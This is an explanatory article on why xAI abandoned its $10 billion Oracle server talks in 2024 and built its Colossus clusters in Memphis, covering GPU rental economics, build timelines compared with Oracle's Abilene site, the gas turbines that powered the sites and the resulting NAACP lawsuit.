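# The end of xAI's $10 billion Oracle server talks and the decision to build Colossus

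## What xAI and Oracle were negotiating, and how the talks ended

In the spring of 2024 xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in 2023, was negotiating to rent more servers from Oracle, the software and cloud company. The deal would have cost xAI about $10 billion over several years and given it the machines to train later versions of Grok, its chatbot. On July 9, 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the talks were over, and Musk confirmed the same day that xAI would build its next system, a cluster of 100,000 chips, itself. That system, in Memphis, Tennessee, became known as Colossus.

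### GPUs, clusters and cloud rental

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia makes the ones discussed here, and its standard model for AI work in 2024 was the H100. Training a large AI model takes far more calculation than one GPU can do in a reasonable time, so engineers network thousands of them into a training cluster. Each GPU processes its share of the data, then the GPUs exchange results and update the model before the next step. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide to the GPU rental business, explain that this traffic comes in bursts, with all the GPUs sending at once. A cluster therefore needs a fast internal network, separate from its ordinary internet connection. Because the GPUs have to exchange results this way, AI companies care a great deal about how many they can put on a single network,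 as well as how many they have in total.

In a cloud rental, the provider owns, houses, powers and repairs the GPUs. The customer pays a rate per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour), and large customers usually commit for a year or more. Renting appealed to a company as young as xAI because it avoided a large upfront purchase. Quartz reported the price of an H100 in December 2023 as $40,000, so the 24,000 that xAI eventually rented from Oracle would have cost close to $1 billion to buy, excluding the building and power connection. Renting was also quick. xAI introduced itself to the public in July 2023 and released its first model, Grok-1, that November.

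### The contract xAI already had

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, disclosed the original contract on an earnings call in September 2023 but, as Mobile World Live noted, did not give its value or length. The only figure he gave was for a group of AI developers, including xAI, that had signed up for more than $4 billion of training capacity in Oracle's cloud, according to CRN's *Oracle Q1 Earnings*. xAI's share of that total is unknown.

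Ellison told investors in December 2023 that Oracle had found enough GPUs for xAI to get the first version of Grok running, but that xAI wanted "a lot more."

Sources give two figures for the number of GPUs xAI rented from Oracle in 2024. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, put it at around 16,000. Musk wrote on July 9 that xAI had contracted for 24,000 H100s from Oracle and had trained its Grok 2 model on them. McKay, in *Musk's xAI Calls off $10 Billion Oracle Server Deal*, dates the lower figure to May and attributes the difference to two months of growth. That may well be right, but the lower figure could also count GPUs in use and the higher one GPUs under contract. Shilov, in *Elon Musk's xAI plans to build 'Gigafactory of Compute' by fall 2025*, reports that Musk had said Grok 2 would need around 20,000 H100s, which at least fits the higher figure.

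The rental was big at either size. Patel and Nishball found that most clusters that specialist GPU clouds were installing in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. Besides Oracle, xAI's sources of computing included Amazon Web Services and spare capacity in the data centers of X, Musk's social network, according to Data Center Dynamics.

### The proposed expansion

The Information first reported the larger deal on May 14, 2024, with a headline describing xAI as "nearing" it, and cited one unnamed person who had been involved in the talks. It reported that xAI was discussing spending $10 billion to rent Oracle's servers "over a period of years", which would make it one of Oracle's largest customers and put the deal on a par with those that OpenAI and Anthropic had struck with bigger cloud companies. On June 11, Oracle (2024) reported that it had signed more than 30 AI contracts, worth over $12.5 billion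 in total, in the quarter that had just ended. The xAI contract alone would have been worth about four fifths of that total.

xAI did not have $10 billion. It was closing a funding round of $6 billion, which it announced later in May, and The Information pointed out that the Oracle deal would oblige it to raise considerably more.

The plan behind these sums came out less than two weeks later. The Information reported that Musk had described a "gigafactory of compute" to investors in a May presentation. It would be a single machine made of 100,000 H100s, and he estimated that Grok 3 would need about that many chips. He wanted it running by the fall of 2025 and said he would hold himself personally responsible for delivering it on time. He also said it would be at least four times the size of the largest GPU clusters at the time, such as Meta's. Reuters' *Elon Musk plans xAI supercomputer,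 The Information reports* (2024) added, from the same report, that xAI could partner with Oracle to develop the machine. Neither company commented.

Nobody has reported how many GPUs the $10 billion would have rented, or at what hourly rate. Market prices allow a rough check on whether the sum and the machine belong together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys buyers and sellers of GPU time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has a price history in which one-year H100 contracts ran from $2.20 to $2.50 per GPU-hour in the second quarter of 2024, leaving out the cheapest and the dearest quarter of the market. Take the midpoint, $2.35, and a year of 8,760 hours:

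100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.35 = about $2.06 billion a year

$10 billion ÷ $2.06 billion a year = about 4.9 years

So $10 billion would have rented the whole gigafactory for nearly five years, which is a plausible contract length. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that two years later, AI developers dominated the market for four- and five-year contracts, with five years the most popular term.

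The price in this calculation is uncertain. Later in 2024, Cheah found in *$2 H100s* that providers were asking $2.85 or more for reservations of at least three years, and expected big clusters to go for at least $2.90. At $2.85, the annual bill rises to $2.5 billion and $10 billion covers four years. Oracle may have charged even more, since Patel and Nishball count it among the traditional cloud companies, whose prices they call very premium, or it may have given such a large customer a discount. The deal also might not have been for H100s alone. Four to five years of the full machine is a fair but unconfirmed reading of "$10 billion over a period of years".

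Patel and Nishball estimate an all-in cost of $283,000 to $318,000 for a server with eight H100s, including its part of the network but not storage. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would cost $3.5 billion to $4 billion. The true figure would be higher, because their estimate is for a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and larger networks need more layers of switches. An owner must also pay for the building, electricity and staff, which a tenant gets as part of the rent. Even so, a $6 billion funding round could in principle cover the purchase of the machines, but not the whole Oracle rental. An owner would, however, have to find most of the money at the start.

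### From March to July 2024

The public record of the talks runs to about four months, and the order of events matters.

- March: xAI began working with officials in Memphis. Quartz has this from Ted Townsend, president of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, who said so in June. Some later accounts date the choice of Memphis itself to March.
- May 14: The Information reported that xAI was near a $10 billion deal with Oracle.
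- May 25: The Information reported Musk's plan for the gigafactory, with Oracle as a possible partner.
- June 5: The Chamber announced that the gigafactory would go into a former factory in Memphis. The announcement, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), described the project as still pending approval by the county's economic development agency, the Tennessee Valley Authority (the federal power company for the region) and other authorities. It made no secret of the scale, which it called the largest investment by a newcomer in the city's history.
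- June 11: Oracle (2024) announced that it would supply computing capacity for OpenAI, in partnership with Microsoft. The same press release listed xAI among the companies already using Oracle's clusters.
- The same week: An unnamed source told the local paper that the Memphis machine could start eight to 12 months ahead of expectations, perhaps as early as August 2024. The story was The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall*.
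- July 2: Surrett and Hardiman (2024), in *Memphis xAI to be complete in late July, early August*, reported that the project was halfway through construction.
- July 9: The Information reported that xAI and Oracle had ended their talks. Musk confirmed on X that xAI was building the 100,000-GPU system itself, "for fastest time to completion", and hoped to begin training on it that same month.

By the time outsiders learned that the talks had ended, xAI had been working in Memphis for weeks and the site was half built. *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (Bajwa and Singh, 2024), a Reuters report, cites a source familiar with the matter who said another customer had already contracted for the capacity under discussion. The news came out on July 9, so the decision must have been made earlier.

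It is hard to say when the break came. xAI's announcement of the Memphis site on June 5 was not necessarily a public rejection of Oracle, because under the May plan Oracle might have helped to develop the gigafactory wherever it stood. According to The Information's sources, Oracle objected, among other things, that xAI's preferred location lacked enough power, which would hardly have concerned Oracle unless it expected to install or run servers there. Bajwa and Singh do not name the location. If it was Memphis, the June announcement committed xAI to a site but left open who would equip it. The July 2 report is better evidence of a break, since a builder that expects to finish within weeks has presumably settled where its servers will come from. Michigan Public reported in September 2024 that officials of the Memphis utility who knew about the project had signed nondisclosure agreements,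 which makes the break even harder to date.

The same gap exists on Oracle's side. Its agreement with OpenAI became public four weeks before the end of its talks with xAI was reported, and Musk referred on July 9 to Oracle's part in an OpenAI cluster, but Reuters' source did not name the customer that took xAI's capacity or say when it signed. The dates fit either explanation, that Oracle sold the capacity because xAI had lost interest or that xAI found the capacity was going elsewhere while it pressed for better terms.

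Much of this account comes from unnamed sources. One of them gave the $10 billion figure in May. In July, several people involved in the talks said they failed because Musk demanded a faster build than Oracle thought possible and Oracle worried about power. Musk confirmed in a post that xAI had rented 24,000 H100s, trained Grok 2 on them, and decided to build the next system internally for speed, but he didn't mention a price. No outlet reported that the talks had produced a signed contract for $10 billion, so headlines about xAI "calling off" a $10 billion deal go too far.

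The older contract stayed in force. Reuters' source said that Oracle was still talking to xAI about xAI's infrastructure needs. In June 2025, Oracle (2025) announced that it would offer Grok to its cloud customers and that xAI would use Oracle's servers to train and run the next generation of its models.

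## xAI's case for building its own cluster, and how fast it was

Musk gave his reasons in the July 9 post that confirmed the end of the talks, which Data Center Dynamics quoted at length. They are all about speed. He did not mention the rent, or what a cluster of his own would cost. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. xAI was behind other AI companies.
2. It could catch up only by being faster than all of them.
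3. The fastest build requires direct control over the work.
4. xAI should therefore build its next systems itself and not rent them.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since xAI had released its first model only eight months earlier. Musk overstated the second when he called speed "the only way to catch up," because a company can also gain ground with better data or training methods. As Semafor pointed out that September, more computing power does not guarantee a better model. Still, bigger clusters had generally produced stronger models, and Musk was in a hurry. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, quotes him as hoping to release Grok 3 by December 2024.

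Musk's third premise, which concerns Oracle, was that xAI needed "our own hands on the steering wheel" and could not be "a backseat driver." Renting is usually faster than building, but no provider had 100,000 H100s on a single network to offer in 2024. The Information described the talks as covering a facility that Oracle would build for xAI. xAI would have had to wait either way, so the choice depended on who could finish sooner.

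Musk called Oracle "a great company" and did not present any of this as a complaint about it. He applied his conclusion only to the 100,000-GPU cluster and the "next major system" after it, and xAI kept the servers it was already renting.

### An empty factory and standard parts

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company's page about Colossus, gives the estimate it started from as 24 months. Musk had heard 18 to 24. Either is ordinary for a new data center. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a 2026 stock-offering document from the company that now owns xAI, puts the industry benchmark at about two years for a 100 MW site on empty land.

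xAI probably saved the most time by using an existing building. It took over a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis, which had about 785,000 square feet and had been empty since 2020. Crews could start on the interior, cooling and wiring without waiting for foundations and walls. The site already had some grid power, though far less than the cluster needed.

Standard parts also helped xAI build quickly. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes how xAI repeated the same block of liquid-cooled GPU server racks, coolant circulation units and Ethernet networking across the floor. Because the liquid removes heat at the rack, the hall needs less special design.

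The servers came from Dell and Supermicro. *Nvidia and Dell shares rise on news of 'AI factory'* (Thomson, 2024) reported that Michael Dell, Dell's chief executive, announced his company's part on June 19, and that Musk replied that Supermicro would also supply servers. If xAI had its own server suppliers by June 19, Oracle had probably dropped out of the plan for Memphis by then, nearly three weeks before the news of July 9.

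xAI also overlapped jobs that builders often do in sequence. It fitted out the hall while it was still arranging power, and it switched on the first GPUs while crews were installing the rest. Grid power arrived in stages, and gas turbines filled the gap.

A cloud company could also use these methods, such as converting a factory and buying racks from Dell. But a company building a cluster for its own use can more easily order billions of dollars' worth of servers before the site has the electricity to run them, because it would bear the loss itself if the power came late.

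### What the 122 days measure

On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that xAI had brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online over the weekend, and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish." He gave no start date, but counting back 122 days from that weekend (August 31 to September 2) puts it between May 1 and May 3. This fits xAI's timeline, which puts the groundbreaking in May.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first construction work, a new road on the site, to April 24. That is 131 days before September 2, so Musk's start date is about right, though it excludes the site selection and talks with Memphis officials that began in March. Hetzner's headline shortens the build to three months, which is right only if counted from the public announcement on June 5.

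The end date is less certain because of questions about electricity. Musk first declared the cluster live on July 22, with 100,000 H100s on a single network. Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that SemiAnalysis estimated only around 32,000 were there, with the rest due by the fourth quarter. It also said training had probably not begun, because a new cluster first needs debugging.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* sets out how Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, reached his view. Satellite images showed 14 mobile generators of 2.5 MW each, and the grid supplied another 8 MW:

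14 × 2.5 MW + 8 MW = 43 MW

Patel estimated that 100,000 GPUs would need about 155 MW, or 1.55 kW each. That is more than twice what an H100 itself draws, because the rest of the server, the network and the cooling also need power. At that rate, 43 MW would run about 28,000 GPUs. Patel thought it could run 32,000 if xAI limited the power each GPU drew. Epoch's estimate for August 11 is close, at 25,000 GPUs and 35 MW of IT power.

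On September 2, the substation serving the site could supply at most 50 MW, according to Lockwood's reference notes on Colossus. If xAI was getting all of that and still had only the 14 generators, it had 85 MW, enough for about 55,000 GPUs but 70 MW less than the full cluster needed. Patel did not expect the new 150 MW substation before the fourth quarter, and according to Tom's Hardware it connected to the grid only in 2025. So xAI either had many more generators by early September or was not running all its GPUs.

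Reporting from that month favors the second possibility. The Information cited two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and the site's power, who believed that fewer than half of the GPUs were in operation. They blamed power or networking equipment. Epoch lists 100,000 GPUs and 139 MW for September 2, but this is weak evidence against their account, because that is the date of Musk's own post and Epoch's timeline relies partly on company disclosures.

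xAI got all 100,000 GPUs working at the same time around the last week of September, Semafor reported, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Counted to that week, the build took about 150 days. The 122 days are best read as the time xAI took to install the cluster and switch part of it on. SpaceX claims more in its stock-offering document, saying that about 100,000 H100s and 130 MW of computing power were online within the 122 days. But the document gives no dates, and Semafor's sources put the first full run about three weeks later.

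Five months is still very fast, and it put xAI a year ahead of the date Musk had given investors.

Some of xAI's other numbers need more care. An even shorter one, 19 days, appears in Tom's Hardware as the time it took to make the machine operational. It can cover only a late stage of the work, presumably from the arrival of the first racks to the first training run. xAI also says that it doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Its own timeline puts the doubled cluster at 276 days after groundbreaking, which is 154 days after the first 100,000:

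276 − 122 = 154 days

The 92 days must therefore start about two months after the first phase ended, around the beginning of November.

### Colossus and the Abilene site

The natural comparison for Colossus is a data center in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe develops and Oracle leases. Oracle and xAI had discussed the site before it went to OpenAI, so it is the closest indication of what xAI would have got if it had kept renting.

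Construction began in June 2024, Oracle started delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, and Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025, that the first phase was live (Crusoe, 2025). That was more than 15 months after construction began, and Colossus 1 had by then been running in full for a year.

Abilene was quick for new construction. The first two buildings took 12 months, counting from September 2024, when they began to go up, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. That was the fastest build Cleanview had measured. The next two buildings were due in March 2026 but were still not online in June, according to Cleanview.

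Converting a site in Memphis was a different job from building a new campus in Texas. Crusoe spent about a year on land and buildings before any racks arrived. Oracle then took about three months to get the first racks into service, about as long as the equivalent work took in Memphis. Most of the difference in time between the two sites comes from the year of work on land and buildings.

xAI's second data center is a better test of whether the first was a fluke. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, start the clock on March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis. By August 22 they counted 119 chillers on the site, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment. xAI, they wrote, had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15.

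Those two figures measure slightly different things. Chillers show that a building is almost ready for GPUs, which come later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) allow a fairer comparison because they use the same method for both sites and count computing equipment in operation. The day counts here are calculated by subtracting Epoch's dates.

| Site | Work begins | Capacity running | Days | IT power |
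|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 131 | 139 MW |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 233 | 239 MW |
| Abilene, building 1 | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 483 | 103 MW |
| Abilene, buildings 1 and 2 | May 31, 2024 | December 24, 2025 | 572 | 206 MW |

Colossus 2 took nearly eight months to reach its first 239 MW, and Abilene took almost 19 months to reach 206 MW. Even on this stricter test, Abilene took about two and a half times as long as xAI's site, the same ratio as in SemiAnalysis's comparison.

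SpaceX gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2 and presents this as an improvement on the 122 days at Colossus 1. But 91 days before October 19 is July 20, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that some racks were already in place that month. The 91 days seem to cover only installing the computers. By Epoch's dates, the first cluster at Colossus 2 took longer than Colossus 1, though it was much larger.

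These dates are approximate. Epoch AI warns that detailed satellite images come at irregular intervals and that companies define "operational" differently, with some counting from the first power draw and others from the day a cluster comes online. An error of a few weeks would still leave most of the 11-month gap.

The sites also use different chips. Colossus 1 opened with H100s, which Nvidia was selling in volume in 2024. Abilene uses newer Blackwell GB200s, which no builder could have bought in large enough numbers to fill a site that year. The newer chips also do more work per megawatt. Epoch rates Abilene's first building at 127,000 H100-equivalents on 103 MW, compared with 100,000 on 139 MW for Colossus 1. Comparing the sites in megawatts therefore slightly understates Abilene's relative computing capacity.

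The biggest gap in the evidence is the delivery date Oracle offered xAI. Neither company has published it, and The Information's sources didn't give it. Oracle might have proposed H100s in an existing building, which could have been ready well before Abilene. The Abilene dates show how long one Oracle project took, but the one offered to xAI could have been faster or slower.

Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a good counterexample to Musk's third premise. Amazon started building it at around the same time as Crusoe started in Abilene. Cleanview reports that Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025, after roughly a year, in new buildings and on grid power. At that point, 14 months after work on it began, Colossus 1 had 278 MW of IT power. Even if Cleanview's figure includes cooling, Anthropic got at least as much capacity in about the same time. Amazon had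 far more experience and money than most builders, so this does not mean that Oracle could have matched it in 2024. But speed does depend on who the landlord is, so "we must build it ourselves" was a judgment about the landlords available to xAI.

xAI also missed some of its own later targets. In July 2024 Musk planned to add 300,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the summer of 2025. By October 2025, Epoch's and SpaceX's figures put about 140,000 GPUs of that generation at the two Memphis sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that xAI expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt of total power, cooling included, within 12 months of starting construction. When Musk said in January 2026 that it had, Tom's Hardware reported satellite evidence of only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch's later estimates imply that the site passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026,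 13 to 16 months after work began. That is still near the fast end of the range of 1 to 3.6 years that Epoch had found across the sites it tracked.

### How long xAI had the largest site

Musk said in July 2024 that Colossus would be the most powerful training cluster in the world "by a large margin." In Epoch AI's list of successive record-holders, ranked by the computing capacity of the whole site, Colossus 1 took first place on September 2, 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. A Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000, so Colossus 1 led by 25%, hardly a large margin. The lead widened in February 2025, when Colossus 1 reached 200,000.

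Colossus 1 lost first place on June 23, 2025, to New Carlisle, which had about 300,000. By Epoch's dates, Colossus 1 had been the largest AI data center for 294 days, or nine and a half months. Counting from late September, when all its GPUs were running, it held first place for about nine months.

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still ranked Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster in full operation, excluding Google's linked data centers. Epoch instead adds up everything on a site, whether or not it all works on one model. Musk wanted to train one large model, so single-cluster size is arguably the better measure for his purpose, and by that measure his lead lasted about a year.

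First place then changed hands several times among Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. xAI won it back in 2026 with Colossus 2. Epoch AI's ranking at the end of November 2026 has Colossus 2 first on both power and computing capacity:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

Colossus 2 passed New Carlisle in power only recently. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from November 6, still listed New Carlisle ahead, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Abilene had been catching up too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists its jump from 618 to 824 MW on November 1, a date estimated from the progress of its last two buildings in satellite images. Epoch says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.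 Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by a factor of only 1.2, so New Carlisle could easily still be ahead. Its lead over Abilene is more likely to be real, at a factor of about 1.5 on power and 1.4 on computing capacity.

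## Oracle's doubts about time and power, and what it did instead

People involved in the talks said Oracle was reluctant because Musk wanted a facility "built faster than Oracle thought possible," as The Information put it, and wanted it in a place that did not have enough power.

Both doubts were reasonable in 2024. A 100 MW data center on empty land normally took about two years. Oracle would also have owned the GPUs, so it stood to lose rent if they arrived before the building or the electricity was ready. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the midpoint of the market in mid-2024, the loss would have been about $5.6 million a day:

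100,000 GPUs × 24 hours × $2.35 = $5.64 million

Nobody has reported the date Musk demanded. He had told investors he was aiming for the fall of 2025, which Oracle could have met, since it and Crusoe had the first Abilene building running by then. Oracle may have been too cautious, but it is more likely that Musk wanted a much earlier date, since by July he hoped to start training within weeks.

Bloomberg (2024) quoted Anurag Rana, an analyst at its research arm, who expected shortages of chips and power to trouble Microsoft and Amazon as well as Oracle.

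### Was the location Memphis?

It is unclear from the reports whether Memphis was the location xAI preferred. Data Center Dynamics wrote that xAI would "instead" build in Memphis, which could mean that xAI had preferred another location or, equally, that it would build instead of renting.

Only two candidate sites are on record, Memphis and Abilene. Abilene is a poor fit because Oracle later leased it. The project there could already offer 200 MW and might reach 1 GW, according to Data Center Dynamics. Memphis fits well because xAI had been working with officials there since March, and the factory started with about 8 MW from the grid, roughly 5% of Patel's 155 MW estimate for the full cluster. Memphis is the best guess, but xAI may have considered a third site that nobody has named.

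### Oracle's response

In the first version of the Reuters story, Bajwa wrote that neither Oracle nor Musk's representatives had immediately responded to requests for comment. The later version, by Bajwa and Singh, added the unnamed source who said the capacity had gone to another customer and that Oracle "continues to engage with xAI on its infrastructure needs."

That reply neither confirmed nor denied the two objections, but it suggested that Oracle had lost a customer for the capacity without losing the revenue.

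Investors reacted before they had that information. Oracle's shares closed at $145.03 on Monday, July 8, up 38% for the year. On Tuesday they fell as much as 4.8%, to $138, Bloomberg reported. The loss later narrowed to less than 4%, according to *A $10 billion deal falls through?* (Li, 2024), but it still ended a seven-day run of gains.

### How xAI powered the first Memphis site

If Oracle did mean Memphis, it was right about the grid. When Musk declared the cluster online in September 2024, the grid could supply less than a third of the power the cluster needed. Mathews (2025) reported in Fortune that the local utility was still working on xAI's original power requests when xAI announced plans to expand.

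xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* (2024) counted 20 of them in early September and reported that xAI had not applied for permits. Its reporter guessed that Musk expected to have grid power by the time anyone shut the turbines down. The fleet later grew to more than 30. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported that the site ran on turbines for more than a year before xAI received a permit in July 2025. Environmental groups are challenging that permit.

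The grid could not supply the cluster on Musk's schedule, but xAI built it anyway. All 100,000 GPUs were working by late September 2024, months before the site's new 150 MW substation connected to the grid. Oracle's objection holds only for a builder that waits for the utility or will not run dozens of turbines before it has permits. It is unknown whether Oracle considered generating its own power for xAI.

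The incentive not to wait is large. Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 155 MW would bring in about $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion a year. In 2024 xAI was using its cluster to train Grok rather than renting it out, so its gain was an earlier model.

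### The turbines in Mississippi

xAI did the same thing on a much larger scale for Colossus 2. The data center is in Memphis, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Again the grid could not deliver enough electricity in time.

This time xAI consulted the regulator first. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told the company that it could run turbines there without air permits for up to 12 months. MDEQ considered the turbines "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). But the federal Environmental Protection Agency has long required permits for such sources, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

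The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 that it would sue, and filed its case in April. The complaint listed at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW. By July, the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW and state regulators had counted 69 turbines, which Gaffney notes was more than double the number xAI had previously acknowledged.

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. It argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The Pentagon was also an xAI customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million.

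Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case in October but refused to dismiss it. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, quotes her reasoning that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act." On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. The case continues, and she has not yet decided on any penalty.

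The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Cleanview estimates that 495 MW of AI computing brings in $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue a year. Profit would be lower, and not all of the plant's output reaches the computers, but the comparison suggests that fines alone would do little to discourage this way of building and that an order to stop running the turbines would matter more.

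### The agreement to remove them

While the lawsuit was pending, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech settled separately with the state. Under an agreed order of July 30, 2026, xAI will remove all 69 temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027 (Engadget, 2026). In the order, MDEQ and the company agree that running the turbines without permits did not violate Mississippi's requirements. Brown's ruling three months later makes that agreement much less useful to xAI in federal court.

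The order also lets 13 turbines run past the 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months, according to News From The States. Those 13 have equipment that reduces nitrogen oxides. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the order allows another year of "illegal air pollution."

A permanent plant of 41 gas turbines, with a capacity of 1.2 GW, will take over. Mississippi approved its permit in March 2026. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), a Russian trade report, comments that little will change for the neighbors, since xAI is replacing gas turbines with gas turbines. That is fair on noise and greenhouse gases, which xAI's permit application puts at more than 6 million tons a year. On local air pollution the new plant should be cleaner for its size:

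Temporary turbines: 1,700 tons ÷ 495 MW = 3.4 tons per MW a year

Permanent plant: 1,300 tons ÷ 1,200 MW = 1.1 tons per MW a year

The first line uses the NAACP's estimate for nitrogen oxides alone, while the second uses the application's figure for harmful air pollutants in general, so the real difference may be larger. Both figures describe what the turbines could emit, not measured emissions.

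### Who bore the cost

xAI got its computing power early, and the people living near the turbines got the exhaust and the noise. Nitrogen oxides are a main cause of smog. The estimate of 1,700 tons a year covers the 27 turbines in the original complaint. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The growth of the fleet probably explains most of the increase.

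Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant with her husband, a landscaper earning $21 an hour, and their children. The children say the noise keeps them awake. Logsdon does not think the family could afford to move. A $7 million sound wall has done little to help.

xAI's defense is that it relied on what the state told it, and MDEQ still maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, says it has also reconfigured electrical equipment at the plant to reduce the noise. None of this disputes that the turbines pollute. It is an argument about who was responsible for requiring a permit, and it applies only to Mississippi. At the first Memphis site, by Semafor's account, xAI installed its turbines without applying for permits at all.

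### How the Abilene site passed to OpenAI

Before the talks ended, Musk had discussed a site in Abilene with Oracle and Crusoe under the code name Project Ludicrous, a joke from the film *Spaceballs*. According to The Information's account, quoted in Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "pounced" when Musk suddenly chose to build for himself, and from June 2024 Oracle worked with Crusoe to develop the site for OpenAI.

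This is the best evidence on which side ended the talks. It places Musk's decision first, in June or earlier, which makes it less likely that Oracle sold the capacity to someone else while xAI was still negotiating. The Information attributed the account to three people who worked on the deal, and they may have had a reason to tell it that way. No one has confirmed that Abilene was the "specific capacity" Reuters' source meant, though the timing fits.

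xAI gave up very little that physically existed. "This was all trees and shrubs back in June last year," Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told The Information in early 2025. Musk had turned down a design and a place in the queue.

Under the new arrangement, Crusoe would build and operate the data center, and Oracle would lease it and install the GPUs. Microsoft would rent the servers from Oracle and provide them to OpenAI. The plan in July 2024 was for 100,000 GPUs, the same number as in Musk's cluster but of the newer GB200 generation.

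Microsoft was in the chain because it was OpenAI's main backer and supplier of computing. Altman wanted more computing than Microsoft was giving him, according to The Information, and OpenAI began dealing directly with Oracle. In January 2025, Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers, with Abilene as the first site.

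### What Oracle gained and what it risked

OpenAI became a far bigger Oracle customer than xAI would have been. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 GW of data center capacity for OpenAI, about 29 times the 155 MW that Patel estimated for Musk's 100,000 GPUs. In the quarter Oracle reported that December, its cloud infrastructure business outsold its software applications for the first time.

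Oracle's shares nevertheless fell 11% after those results. Fortune (2025) reported that investors wanted the company to explain how it would adjust its spending if OpenAI's demand changed. Oracle has to finance data centers and servers long before rent covers their cost, so a large contract with one young company leaves it with large debts if that company cuts back.

A smaller version of that problem appeared in March 2026. Oracle and OpenAI had been discussing an expansion of Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW since mid-2025, but dropped it after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts, according to Insurance Journal. Earlier in the year, winter weather had knocked out some of the liquid cooling and taken buildings offline for days, which strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

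OpenAI said it had put the capacity planned for the Abilene expansion in other locations, and the 4.5 GW agreement stayed on track. The Information reported that after OpenAI declined, Oracle planned to go ahead for a different AI customer and then decided against it, so Oracle made the final decision. Meta considered the site, and Microsoft eventually took it. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the site will cost $25.5 billion and have 672 MW of IT power by the end of 2027. Oracle gave up some growth there but also avoided a very large bill.

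Shareholders have not given Oracle much credit for the exchange. On the day news of the dropped expansion came out, its shares closed at $152.96, only about 5% above their price on the eve of the xAI report in July 2024, though many other things moved the shares in those 20 months. Still, xAI would hardly have been a safe alternative, since it was raising $6 billion when it discussed a $10 billion contract. Either customer would have relied on investors' money to pay Oracle's rent.

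### Oracle and xAI since 2024

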